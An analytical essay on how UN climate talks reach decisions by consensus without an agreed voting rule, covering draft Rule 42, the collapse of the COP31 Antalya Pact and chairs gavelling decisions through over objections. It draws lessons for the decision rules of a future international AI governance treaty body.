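# What UN Climate Consensus Rules Teach About Decision Procedures for International AI Governance

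## How the UN climate talks decide without a voting rule

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is the treaty under which nearly all states negotiate about global warming. Its governing body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), has met almost every year since 1995. A "Party" is a state or regional organisation that has joined the treaty. The COP has never agreed on a voting rule, so it decides by consensus. What do three decades of deciding this way imply for states now choosing how to make joint decisions about artificial intelligence?

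That choice comes up in three settings. At the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments negotiate a non-binding declaration that each then endorses or declines. A treaty on AI, if states ever conclude one, would probably need a governing body similar to the COP, and negotiators would have to write its decision rule. Small coalitions of states can also act without waiting for others to agree, for instance on testing AI models. The climate record is most relevant to the treaty body, because its designers would face the same drafting problem that the climate negotiators failed to solve.

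### Consensus, unanimity and the last-resort vote

Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote when no participant formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every participant must actively agree. A state that dislikes a decision can stand aside, which means it makes no formal objection and lets the chair declare consensus. A body may hold a last-resort vote only after efforts at consensus have failed, and the proposal usually needs a large majority to pass.

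In a hypothetical case, ten states are considering a proposal to report serious AI accidents to one another. Nine speak in favour and the tenth stays silent. Under unanimity the proposal fails, since only nine states have agreed to it. Under consensus the chair asks for objections, hears none and adopts it, even if the tenth state privately disagrees. If the tenth state does object, there is no consensus, and the proposal fails unless the rules provide another way to decide. If they allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, the chair can continue negotiations for a while, conclude that further talk is useless and call the vote, which the nine win because only seven votes are needed.

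The climate regime has no operational definition of consensus, according to *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024). The secretariat's 2017 handbook for presiding officers follows general UN practice in equating consensus with the absence of stated objections. Chairs therefore gavel decisions through with the words "I hear no objections, it is so decided". Yet Simon Stiell, the head of the secretariat, has described a process in which all Parties must agree on "every word, every comma, every full stop", which is close to unanimity. Some chairs, by contrast, have declared consensus despite an open objection.

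### What the treaty's text provides

Article 7 of the convention, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, requires the COP to adopt its rules of procedure "by consensus" at its first session. The rules must cover decision-making wherever the convention itself does not, and they may include "specified majorities" for particular decisions, so the drafters plainly had voting in mind. Article 18 also gives each Party one vote and lets a regional organisation, such as the European Union, cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty, provided that none of them votes separately. But the convention does not state how many votes an ordinary decision needs to pass.

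Article 15 of the UNFCCC does allow a vote on amendments to the convention. The Parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they exhaust those efforts, three-fourths of the Parties present and voting may adopt an amendment as a last resort. Oddly, the COP can on paper adopt an amendment to its founding treaty even if almost a quarter of those voting oppose it, but it cannot adopt a routine decision about a work programme if one Party objects and the chair respects the objection. An adopted amendment still needs ratification by individual governments, however, so the Parties could end up working under different rules.

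The gap has lasted because a voting rule is a rule of procedure, and Article 7 requires consensus for rules of procedure. Any Party that wants to keep its power to block decisions can therefore block a voting rule, however many others want it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around this in 2011 by proposing to amend Articles 7 and 18, which would have required only the three-fourths majority set out in Article 15. They never gathered enough support, and the COP has left their proposal on its agenda without discussing it since 2018.

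The climate negotiators wrote only the majority for amendments into their treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid the same circular problem by also including the majority for ordinary decisions, or by letting the first meeting adopt its rules by a vote. It is less clear whether reluctant states would join on those terms.

### Draft Rule 42 and the dispute of 1995

The voting rule exists as a draft. Rule 42 of the draft rules of procedure, which the secretariat reissued in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), is entirely in square brackets, which mark text the Parties have not agreed on. It offers two alternatives for matters of substance, and Alternative A contains further brackets.

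| Type of decision | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters of substance | Consensus, with a two-thirds last-resort vote | Consensus only |
| Adopting a protocol (a further treaty under the convention) | Not settled: consensus, a three-fourths vote, or no special rule | Consensus only |
| Finance | Not settled: consensus for the main finance decisions, or no special rule | Two-thirds vote |
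| Procedure | Simple majority | Simple majority |

The two-thirds fallback in Alternative A was not unusual. According to Depledge, the secretariat had modelled the draft on the rules of earlier treaties, chiefly the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Depledge adds that negotiators had worked under the same fallback while writing the climate convention but never used it.

Members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, above all Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued before the first COP in Berlin in 1995 that there should be no last-resort vote at all. They wanted the next treaty to require consensus so that they could stop a strong one. Small island states and Germany had already tabled draft protocols, some with binding emission targets for developed countries. Lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised the exporters, at times passing notes to delegates in the plenary hall.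 The United States, France and other donors also wanted a veto, insisting on consensus for decisions about money, where developing countries wanted a vote. Negotiators were nearing a compromise on finance, which would have required a double majority of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries refused it. OPEC then proposed a three-fourths vote on everything, including finance, which the donors were certain to reject. With no agreement in sight, the COP decided to apply all the draft rules except Rule 42. At the second session, the president ruled that this arrangement should continue, and it has ever since.

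More than one group of states is responsible for the climate talks' reliance on consensus. Depledge puts the main responsibility on the oil exporters and their advisers, and the evidence about their motives is strong. But rich countries also held out for a veto over the subject on which they expected to lose votes. A similar pattern could arise in an AI treaty body that has money to distribute or power over who may buy advanced chips, with each state favouring voting in general but wanting an exception where it would be outnumbered.

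The most serious attempt at a bargain came two years later, when Chen Chimutengwende of Zimbabwe, president of the second COP, consulted ministers. *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (Chimutengwende, 1997) lists the eight positions that emerged. They ranged from consensus on everything to a two-thirds vote on everything, and several in between required separate majorities of industrialised and other countries. Chimutengwende proposed two options, a three-fourths majority and a seven-eighths majority, each covering protocols and finance as well as ordinary decisions.

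The number of votes needed to pass a decision would depend heavily on the majority chosen and on how many Parties were present. The convention then had 171 Parties. If all of them voted, a seven-eighths majority would take 150 votes, so 22 opponents could stop a decision. But the draft rules require only two-thirds of the Parties, then 114, to be present for a decision, and a three-fourths majority of 114 is 86, barely half the membership. Abstentions would lower the number further, since the draft of Rule 42 counts only votes for and against. The seven-eighths option was meant to reassure states that feared being overridden, and Chimutengwende reported "a certain interest" in it, but the Parties kept to their positions at the third COP in Kyoto. They also did not take up Chimutengwende's more modest suggestion to adopt the undisputed rules formally and leave the majorities for later, and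 the entire set is still a draft.

Some voting rules do apply. Rule 34, for example, requires an immediate majority vote when a Party appeals against a chair's ruling on a point of order. But delegates hardly ever use these rules. Depledge finds only a handful of procedural votes, all by show of hands in subordinate bodies and none in the COP itself. The best-known was in June 2013, when a Polish chair put a challenge to the vote and very many delegations abstained, probably because they did not know what to do. The one ballot with large practical consequences was in 1995, when the Parties chose Bonn as the seat of the secretariat over three rounds. The chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, insisted on calling it an "informal confidential survey". The habit of not voting is now an obstacle separate from the missing rule, and a body that adopted a last-resort vote after years without one might well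 not use it.

### The reform talks of 2025 and 2026

Each COP president still consults the Parties on the rules of procedure, mostly as a formality. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, the presidency tried to end this practice. Its representative, Liliam Chagas, proposed that the draft rules, except Rule 42 on voting, continue to apply automatically until the COP decided otherwise, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025). The item would have stayed on future agendas in abeyance, so that Parties could revive it. The Arab Group was open to leaving the matter in abeyance, but the EU, after conferring with others on the floor, called for continued engagement at COP31. The presidency had to report a lack of consensus, and the proposal failed.

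Russia, Belarus and Ukraine proposed a second agenda item, on decision-making in general, in 2013, after the chair of the previous year's conference had overruled them. At Belém, Russia recalled that its concerns were inconsistent practice and the power of presiding officers. Ukraine withdrew its proposal, and the EU suggested moving the subject to a less prominent forum. "Reform" of decision-making can therefore mean nearly opposite things. Advocates of voting want a lawful way to override an objector, while Russia wants to make it harder for a chair to override one without a lawful basis.

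The advocates of voting were more active a year later at COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report for 12 November 2026, which Goodfellow (2026) quotes at length in *The COP we need*, describes the main exchange. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, asked to discuss the implications of the different voting options and proposed a working group or something similar. Monaco supported the idea. The Arab Group opposed it and said consensus was "the only way forward", but was willing to consider a procedural proposal from the presidency. The EU would accept that proposal if Parties could reopen the discussion at any time. The Environmental Integrity Group, a negotiating bloc that includes Mexico, went furthest by calling for the adoption of the draft rules "including the rule on voting", as part of a package that ministers would work out by COP32 in 2027 and begin to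 apply at COP33. The package also included smaller delegations and a COP only every two or three years.

Others made the case outside the consultations. Vanuatu's environment minister, Ralph Regenvanu, complained in an interview that a "small group of states" was blocking the rest, according to The Straits Times' *At COP31, Vanuatu slams ‘small group of states’ blocking climate progress* (2026), which also names Panama among the countries pressing for majority voting. How much support they had is hard to judge, because the presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) does not indicate how many Parties held each view. It lists "consensus required for negotiated outcomes" among the views the presidency heard on a possible cover decision, the overarching political text that a climate conference may adopt alongside its technical decisions.

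On 16 November the COP31 Presidency published its first draft of that text, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). It had 144 paragraphs, and Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) called it a collection of divergent priorities, some of which had no chance of agreement. Paragraphs 136 to 138, which Goodfellow reprints, dealt with reform. The COP would recognise the need to keep the process "consensus based", among other qualities. It would then launch high-level consultations, under the presidencies of COP31, COP32 and COP33, on how the talks are organised and how decisions are made. Parties and outside groups would send in their views, and a dialogue in June 2027 would lead to a summary for COP32, where the aim was to adopt recommendations.

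Paragraph 136 mentions consensus as something to maintain, but paragraph 137 omits it from the list of what the consultations must preserve, which includes transparency, inclusivity and the Party-driven nature of the process. A supporter of voting could have read the omission as leaving room for voting, and an opponent could have pointed to paragraph 136. None of the three paragraphs mentions a vote or Tuvalu's working group.

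The paragraphs never took effect, because COP31 ended without a cover decision, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write in *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the Parties also reached no consensus on the separate item on decision-making and applied Rule 16, which automatically carries unfinished items over to the next session. Rule 16 is one of the draft rules that the COP has applied since 1995 but never adopted.

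On 3 December, Stiell (2026) set out in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* how the secretariat would respond to the conference's "confronting conclusion". It would try to give successive presidencies a common multi-year strategy, advise them more actively and keep up diplomacy between the yearly meetings. These measures do not include a voting rule. Stiell offers the secretariat's support for further changes to the process if the Parties agree to request them. Under Article 7, agreement on a voting rule would have to be by consensus.

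## How a single objector gains power under consensus

When one formal objection can stop a decision, a state can threaten to object unless it gets a weaker text or a favour on another subject. A holdout is a participant that withholds its agreement, either to stop a decision or to extract a concession.

Suppose that one of the ten states negotiating over AI accident reports is home to a large AI developer that does not want to report accidents. The other nine believe the state's threat to block agreement because it loses little if the talks fail. The drafters therefore weaken the proposal before it reaches the final meeting. They might limit the duty to accidents that kill someone, or let each government decide which accidents are serious. If that is not enough, the nine can offer something else, such as access to their testing facilities. If no offer works, the talks end and the developer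 carries on as before, as its government wanted.

A state that threatens to block agreement may never have to object in public. The minutes of the final meeting would show ten states agreeing on a weak text, and no veto. The threat would be much less convincing if that state badly wanted to see the other nine's accident reports, because it would then lose something if the talks failed.

### A model with five states

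In a simple model, five states negotiate over a level of action, such as the depth of emission cuts or the strictness of AI safety tests. The status quo is 0, and the states' preferred levels are 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9. Each state accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to its preferred level as the status quo is, so it accepts anything up to twice that level. The state that prefers 4, for example, accepts at most 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is.

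| Preferred level | Highest level accepted | Rule under which this limit caps the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Consensus |
| 4 | 8 | Four of five |
| 6 | 12 | Three of five |
| 7 | 14 | – |
| 9 | 18 | – |

Under consensus, the five states can adopt at most 2. If only four had to agree, they could adopt up to 8, because the most reluctant state could no longer block them. A simple majority could adopt up to 12, but no state prefers more than 9, so none has a reason to propose 12.

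The gap between 2 and 8 is so wide because one state is far more reluctant than the rest. If the preferred levels were 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, consensus would allow levels up to 10, which is more than any state wants, so the choice of rule would hardly matter. But if one state preferred a level below the status quo of 0, such as −1, it would reject every increase, and consensus would leave the group at 0 whatever levels the other four preferred.

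The outcome can also fall below 2, because the other states do not know the reluctant state's exact limit and that state gains by understating it. If it persuades them that it will accept nothing above 1, they will probably settle on 1, the level it prefers.

The four could instead get a stronger text by offering the reluctant state a concession on another subject. Moving from 2 to 4 would put that state three units from its preferred level instead of one, so the concession must be worth two units to it. Each of the other four gains two units from the move, eight in all. The bargain is clearly worthwhile if the states can compare their gains and losses, but each of the four would like the others to make the concession, and any state that sees it made has a reason to hold out next time.

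### Why numbers matter, and why the simple arithmetic misleads

A larger group is more likely to contain a holdout. If each state has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all states in a group of 20 accept it is about 36%. If only 16 of the 20 had to accept, the proposal would pass more than 99% of the time. For 195 states, roughly the number in the climate talks, the chance that all accept is about 1 in 22,000. Each of the 195 would need a 99.6% chance of accepting for the proposal to have an even chance of passing.

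Climate conferences adopt dozens of decisions by consensus, so this calculation must be wrong, mainly because it assumes that states decide independently. The EU negotiates as a bloc for its 27 member states, and the African Group has 54 members. If the 195 states formed 15 blocs, each accepting with probability 0.95, the chance of consensus would be about 46%. Drafters also revise a text until the likely objectors can accept it, other states offer those objectors side payments, and few governments want to be the only one to object.

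These ties can also work against agreement. A state that would never object alone may object alongside allies, and when the EU objects, 27 states object at once. An AI body with 20 members would still reach consensus more easily than one with 195, but its chances would depend less on the number of members than on whether the most reluctant state was a member and had allies there.

### The Antalya Pact

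At COP31 in Antalya, two camps with opposite aims both threatened to refuse to agree to the proposed cover decision, which the presidency named the Antalya Pact. The presidency's duties were split between Murat Kurum, Türkiye's environment minister, who was president of the conference, and Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, who led the negotiations.

According to Carbon Brief, the first draft, of 16 November, reaffirmed the agreement reached at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 on "transitioning away from fossil fuels", called for accelerated action to phase them out, and welcomed a voluntary roadmap prepared by Brazil. The presidency explained in a note that the draft was "not intended to reflect consensus". The Straits Times' *COP31 draft deal calls for ‘accelerated action’ to exit fossil fuels* (2026) reports that Bowen described it as something to whittle down. Russia and the Arab Group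 rejected it at once, according to Goodfellow.

Three days later, the presidency had cut the text from 144 paragraphs to 80. Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026) compares the two versions. The second did not mention fossil fuels, the Dubai paragraph about them or Brazil's roadmap. Developing countries also lost wording, including a goal of $120 billion a year for adapting to climate change and a call for rich countries to phase out climate-related trade restrictions by the end of 2027. Even the paragraphs on reforming the talks were weaker, and postponed a summary report from COP32 to COP34.

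Some of this shortening would have happened under any decision rule, since the first draft was a wish list. The removal of the fossil-fuel wording is better evidence of a holdout's influence because there is testimony about who wanted it out. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Bowen later told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Saudi Arabia had said "these words must be out". Jacqueline Peel and Kathryn Bowen, climate researchers at the University of Melbourne, write in allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026) that Saudi Arabia and Russia worked together to block any reference to fossil fuels. The hosts then offered a trade in which the text would leave out fossil fuels and instead support electrification "with the greatest possible use of clean energy". That seems to have satisfied Saudi Arabia.

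Resistance to Brazil's roadmap was wider. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation often critical of rich countries, cite unnamed sources to report that on the evening of 21 November the EU and some island states and least developed countries told the presidency they would reject any outcome without the roadmap. By their account, negotiators from several other developing-country groups, including the Arab Group, then went to the Australian team, and some warned that they could not join a consensus on a cover decision that included voluntary initiatives such as the roadmap. Nobody had seen a new text for two days, so both camps were trying to shape the next draft by saying in advance what they would refuse.

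The COP31 Presidency looked for a compromise between them. Its draft of 2 a.m. on 22 November opens by recalling "the United Arab Emirates Consensus in its entirety". That is the name of the whole Dubai package, so the draft referred to the fossil-fuel agreement without mentioning fossil fuels. The version that went to the plenary kept this wording. Goodfellow points out that it also set a quantity and a deadline for carbon capture, the technology that oil producers tend to favour.

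The EU rejected the text. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the bloc, told the plenary, "We will not accept a COP that greenwashes fossil fuels." *COP31 Climate Summit That Could Not Say 'Fossil Fuels'* (Fletcher, 2026) also lists the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu among those that rejected it. *Who gets to explain a failure?* (The COP Observatory, 2026), an eyewitness account by the political scientist Jen Iris Allan, reports that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin adds Vanuatu and Belize but records the UK only as warning against a retreat from earlier agreements.

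Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) puts the number of objectors at 32 or more, whereas Winters and Bittle's *How COP31 became climate diplomacy’s ‘darkest moment’* (2026) puts it at more than 90. The lower figure is more convincing, because the EU's 27 members and the five other objectors that the Bulletin names add up to 32. Allan found that journalists had overcounted the objectors by including every country that signed a letter about fossil fuels.

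Accounts also differ on who was chairing the session when the pact failed. Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), posted within an hour or so of the event, names a vice-president from Azerbaijan. The official papers do not resolve this. The conference's document register lists the text as UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact. Draft decision -/CMA.8. Proposal by the President* (2026), which identifies who submitted it but not who chaired the session. The other evidence points strongly to Kurum. Allan watched him open the item, and Chatterjee and Kung report that he presided over the last part of the plenary. *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes his announcement: "I understand that there is no agreement on this text." The formal report of the session, usually published some months after a conference, should confirm that he was chairing.

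The conference still adopted many other decisions. Stiell lists progress on measuring adaptation, a three-year extension of the programme on a just transition for workers and communities, and new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund and for technology transfer. The Parties did not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for national climate plans, according to Chatterjee and Kung. Peel and Kathryn Bowen note that no rule requires a cover decision, which is an addition to the formal negotiations. A state therefore had fairly little to lose by rejecting it. The 2 a.m. draft would have set up a two-year work programme on mountains and climate change, but the larger programmes had their own decisions. A state that blocked the Adaptation Fund's arrangements, by contrast, would have had to answer to the developing countries that rely on its money.

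### Why the most ambitious states objected

The five-state model explains why the fossil-fuel wording disappeared but not why the EU refused. In the model, the state that prefers 9 accepts a text at 2 because that is better than no text. But in Antalya, some of the states that wanted the strongest text refused to accept a weaker one.

One reason is that the Dubai agreement already existed and would remain in force if the Antalya Pact failed. Suppose that the Dubai agreement stands at 3 and that a new text would be read as 2. The states that prefer 4, 6, 7 and 9 would rather keep 3 than accept 2, and the reluctant state rejects anything above 3. Under consensus, the group therefore cannot move in either direction. The same holds whenever the status quo lies between the lowest and highest preferred levels. Under a four-of-five rule, the group could rise as far as 5.

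Whether the text was a step back is disputed. Goodfellow reports that Haitham Al Ghais, the secretary general of OPEC, argued that it recalled the Dubai agreement in full and that oil producers had been willing to accept it. That is a fair legal point, but the objectors feared what governments and companies would conclude from a major climate text that did not name the main cause of climate change.

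A state may also dislike endorsing a text it considers bad, even if the text takes nothing away from it. Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, the lead negotiator of the Marshall Islands, told Reuters that she would sleep well knowing she had not signed up to carbon capture. In the model, such a state has a minimum it will endorse as well as a maximum. If the state that prefers 9 will endorse nothing below 5, and the most reluctant state accepts nothing above 2, no wording can satisfy both. Under a four-of-five rule, texts from 5 to 8 could still be adopted.

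A veto is therefore useful to any state that prefers no text to the text on offer, whether it wants more action or less. Critics of consensus usually have in mind the states that want less, and over a long period those states probably benefit more, because the absence of new decisions suits them. But an AI treaty body would also have members that wanted strict rules. They might block a weak testing standard for fear that companies would treat compliance as proof of safety. If the body had no standard, a weak one might still be better than nothing, and these members would have to judge whether adopting it would make a stronger one harder to get later.

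### Panama's veto against the veto

Panama used its right to object partly to try to end that right. On 19 November its environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, wrote to the two presidencies that Panama would stay out of any consensus and "formally object in the closing plenaries" to decisions that did not lead to an outcome consistent with its principles. Carbon Brief's *Panama will ‘formally object to’ COP31 outcome* (2026) confirmed that the letter was authentic and paraphrases eight demands. One was that the talks should decide by simple majority when consensus is not possible. Others included a cap on global oil production at current levels, climate finance from both oil producers and developed countries, and joint negotiations under the UN conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification, which would help countries with small delegations.

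A state that expects to do better under majority rule has to win that change under consensus, where an objection is its strongest tool. Using one to demand voting is therefore less contradictory than it looks. Panama would also have given up its power to stop a decision alone if a simple majority had been adopted.

The letter was a weak bargaining move, however, and it brought majority voting no closer. A threat works when the other side can tolerate meeting the demand, and Saudi Arabia was never going to accept a limit on oil production to save a cover decision it could do without. The threat was also too broad to be believable. The hosts could not grant any of the eight demands, and carrying out the threat in full would have meant blocking decisions that other developing countries wanted. The conference adopted a series of those decisions, so Panama evidently let them pass. It did object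 to the Antalya Pact, alongside the EU and several island states.

Saudi Arabia's demand was much narrower. It wanted a few words removed, which the drafters could do in minutes, and everyone believed it would object if they did not. It is easier for a holdout to keep something out of a text than to add something, because every other potential objector must also accept an addition.

### Who was to blame

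Each camp blamed the other for the failure. The EU, Panama and their allies said the pact failed because oil producers had removed the fossil-fuel wording. Chatterjee and Kung blame EU "brinkmanship" and report that many developing countries were ready to adopt the text despite its faults. The African Group emphasized money. The COP Observatory reports that the group could support the pact despite objecting to parts of it, but complained that the promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 had no baseline or figure. Allan adds that this argument got far less attention than the EU's, partly because Kurum interrupted the group's speaker and partly because the EU delegation left the hall to brief the press while the Arab Group was speaking.

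Others blamed the hosts. An editorial in *The Hindu*, quoted by Carbon Brief, faulted them for pushing a cover text early, when such texts usually emerge at the end as a synthesis. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, rejects the word "collapse" and sees the episode as a warning to presidencies that focus on cover decisions at the expense of the negotiations.

The two camps' accounts are compatible on the main facts. If the oil producers had accepted explicit wording, the EU would have had much less reason to refuse, and if the EU had accepted the indirect reference, the pact would probably have passed, so the failure required both refusals. The EU refused publicly, days after Saudi Arabia's refusal had shaped the text during drafting. Judging a consensus body by the objections made in its final session therefore misses much of the influence of holdouts. The minutes of an AI treaty body would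 be misleading in the same way unless it also published its successive drafts and who had asked for the changes.

The African Group's position also fits the model. A state that will accept the text with or without the paragraph it wants gives the drafters little reason to keep that paragraph. The group spoke for 54 countries, more than the number that rejected the pact, yet the final text contained no figure for adaptation finance. This was partly because donors were reluctant to pay, but they also risked little by refusing, because the group was willing to let the text pass without a figure.

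### Whether the veto protects small states

Defenders of consensus argue that it protects small states. Without it, a majority could impose a decision on a country that has few diplomats, little money and no other way to resist. Consensus makes the majority find out what such a country can accept. It may also improve compliance, since a government is more likely to carry out a decision it could have blocked.

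Small states disagree about voting. Tuvalu, Vanuatu and Panama are pressing for a discussion of voting or for voting itself. But in the meetings on the last weekend in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung, other island states and least developed countries stressed the importance of consensus and asked the presidency not to cross any Party's red lines. Some worried about signals that would hurt their economies. Each government's position seems to depend on whether it fears more that a majority will impose something on it or that a few large states will block what it needs.

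Antalya only weakly supports the defence. The Marshall Islands, population roughly 40,000, had the same formal right to object as the EU and used it. But the EU's objection alone would probably have stopped the pact, so the episode does not show what the Marshall Islands could have achieved on their own. A small state that objects alone is also easier to pressure. Chatterjee and Kung's sources claim that EU ministers took a "threatening tone" with one developing country over the roadmap. The sources are anonymous, but the practice they describe is familiar. Saudi Arabia can withstand such pressure far more easily than a country that depends on aid.

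Small states would still have some power under majority rule, though they could no longer block a decision alone. Each Party would have one vote, so Tuvalu's would count as much as China's, and a large group of small states could decide a close vote.

Consensus does not dilute every text. The Dubai agreement was the first decision of the climate talks to call for a transition away from fossil fuels, and the Parties, oil exporters included, adopted it by consensus. A reluctant state sometimes accepts more than it would like because it wants another part of the package or does not want to be the only one blamed. But the Dubai wording proved hard to build on. Chatterjee and Kung note that the Parties could not agree to include the roadmap in the final decision at COP30, and a year later in Antalya the hosts could not get even the original phrase into a text that all would accept. The dilution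 there came from more than one side. Oil producers got the fossil-fuel wording removed, and the same draft dropped the $120 billion goal that developing countries wanted.

The defence of consensus is strongest when a decision would impose a burden on a small state, such as a costly reporting duty, because blocking the decision leaves that state no worse off than before. It is much weaker when the small state needs others to act. Tuvalu can veto a text on emissions, but doing so won't stop the sea from rising. Most countries would be in a similar position in an AI treaty body, because they have no leading AI developer and would mainly want other governments to test models, report accidents and share what they learn. A veto would let them refuse obligations but could not make those governments do any of this. The few states that host the leading developers would gain more from a veto, since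 their companies could continue as before whenever the body failed to agree.

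## How chairs declare consensus over objections

In chair-managed consensus, the presiding officer judges whether consensus exists and declares it, sometimes despite objections. A veto therefore works only if the chair recognises it. Alden Meyer, a veteran observer of the climate talks, recalls in The Financial Express' *No consensus on what consensus is* that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected when negotiators adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the French president of the session brought the gavel down anyway. According to Depledge, the 1995 decision that launched the Kyoto Protocol negotiations also passed despite objections from a few states.

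### From private consultations to the gavel

Chairs do most of their work before the plenary. They meet the states that disagree, often without the others present, look for trades that would let each of them accept a text, and can then write that text themselves. Under the rules in UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), a proposal normally needs a Party to sponsor it, but a chair may submit one without a sponsor. The chair may also waive the requirement that delegates receive a proposal by the day before they discuss it. Presidents tend to offer the most contested texts as a package, so that a state that blocks one decision risks losing others it wants.

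Adopting a decision in the plenary can take seconds. The chair checks that all the negotiating groups are in the hall, announces the item, looks around for raised nameplates, says there are no objections and brings down the gavel. A delegate who thinks the chair is breaking the rules can raise a point of order by holding up both arms in an inverted V, and the chair is supposed to deal with it at once. After the gavel falls, states may explain how they interpret the decision or which parts they reject, and ask for their statements to go on the record.

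Chairs have discretion at almost every step. They decide how long to look round the hall for objections. Speakers often leave unclear whether an angry speech is a formal objection or only a statement for the record, so chairs decide that too. They also decide whether to present a text at all. According to The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP*, a president who finds consensus impossible will not put the item forward. More unusually, the presidency in Antalya put its pact before the plenary and then accepted the objections instead of forcing the text through.

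The gavel also changes how many states it takes to stop a decision. Before it falls, one formal objection should be enough. Afterwards, the draft rules allow the same session to reconsider a decision only if two-thirds of the Parties present and voting agree, and a Party that appeals against a chair's ruling on a point of order needs a majority to overturn it. A chair who gavels quickly can therefore deprive a lone objector of its veto. The objector then needs other Parties' votes to reverse the decision, and since delegates hardly ever vote, the decision stands.

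The secretariat's guide gives chairs little support for declaring consensus over an open objection. It quotes a 2002 opinion by the UN's Legal Counsel, under which consensus can exist despite reservations and critical statements as long as no state formally objects or challenges the existence of consensus. But the guide does not bind chairs, and the foreword to the latest edition, UNFCCC (2025), calls it "not a legal instrument".

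### Five contested plenaries

Chairs have handled objections in very different ways at five conferences since 2009.

| Conference | Who objected | What the chair did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries, among them Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu | The chair did not declare consensus, and the COP only took note of the Copenhagen Accord. | Negotiators took the work forward in Cancún the next year. |
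| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia, which thought the agreements too weak | Patricia Espinosa heard the objection and gavelled the agreements through. | Delegates cheered. Bolivia spoke of a betrayal of UN values. |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | Abdullah al-Attiyah ignored Russia's request for the floor and gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. | The three countries blocked part of the talks in June 2013. |
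| Baku, 2024 | India, followed by others including Nigeria and Bolivia | The president gavelled through a new finance goal before India could speak. | The goal stood: at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. |
| Belém, 2025 | Panama, Uruguay, Colombia, the EU and others | André Corrêa do Lago gavelled through the decisions, then suspended the session when delegates protested. | The decisions stood. The president apologised and proposed further work on one of them. |

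Bolivia objected in both Copenhagen and Cancún, but the objection blocked adoption only in Copenhagen. There, five other countries objected with it, and a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, had drafted the accord. In Cancún, Bolivia objected alone, and Mexico had consulted widely beforehand. Delegates also feared that a second failure in a row would end the UN process. Any of these differences might explain why Espinosa could declare consensus over an objection and the Danish chair could not, but two cases alone are not enough to tell which ones mattered.

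Espinosa let Bolivia speak and then rejected its claim to a veto. In Doha, Baku and Belém, the objectors complained that the chair had not given them the floor in time. Denying objectors the floor is more insulting, but it is convenient for the chair because, under the Legal Counsel's definition, a formal objection prevents consensus, whereas an objection made after the gavel can be treated as a statement about a decision already adopted.

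This method nearly failed at the Belém plenary. The dispute was mainly about indicators for measuring progress on adaptation to climate change. Experts had spent two years preparing a list of 100, but the day before the plenary the presidency proposed a partly new list of 59. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025), Panama protested after the gavel that the president had ignored its attempt to raise concerns, with support from Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay and Ecuador. The EU said it could not accept the decision. Colombia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions because it did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels.

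Corrêa do Lago suspended the session for more than an hour. The Global Observatory reports that some veterans in the hall worried that letting a late objection undo a gavelled decision would set a precedent India might use to reopen the Baku finance goal. When the session resumed, Corrêa do Lago announced that the secretariat had confirmed the decisions as adopted. He said he had not been aware of the points of order, promised to record the objections, and asked the secretariat to prepare best practices for avoiding a repeat.

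The reactions depended more on who had won than on principle. Russia, which had complained for years that it had been ignored in Doha, praised the presidency's "stellar work" and compared the Latin American delegates to children grabbing sweets. India, whose request to speak in Baku had gone unanswered, joined Saudi Arabia in warning against renegotiating adopted decisions.

### Whether consensus means unanimity

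In *Unanimity or standing aside?*, Rietig, Peringer and colleagues (2023) examined how chairs decide that consensus exists. They analysed the climate regime's official texts and reviewed the literature on international law and on facilitation, which means running meetings that decide by agreement. They also drew on observation of the talks from 2009 to 2022, including seven COPs and the mid-year meetings in Bonn.

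They found that most chairs treat any expressed objection as enough to block consensus, which in effect requires unanimity. In their example, from an informal meeting in Bonn in June 2019, the talks had stalled and the co-facilitator suggested continuing without observers. One negotiator objected, saying that a presiding officer should not overstep in a Party-driven process, and the co-facilitator dropped the idea. Nobody asked how serious the objection was or what the other delegates thought.

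Rietig and colleagues also found that chairs have become more flexible about consensus since Cancún, but that they use this flexibility rarely, when a major agreement is at stake. Laurent Fabius, president of the 2015 Paris conference, for instance, gave Nicaragua the floor only after gavelling through the Paris Agreement. Negotiators therefore cannot predict whether an objection will stop a decision, delay it or have no effect.

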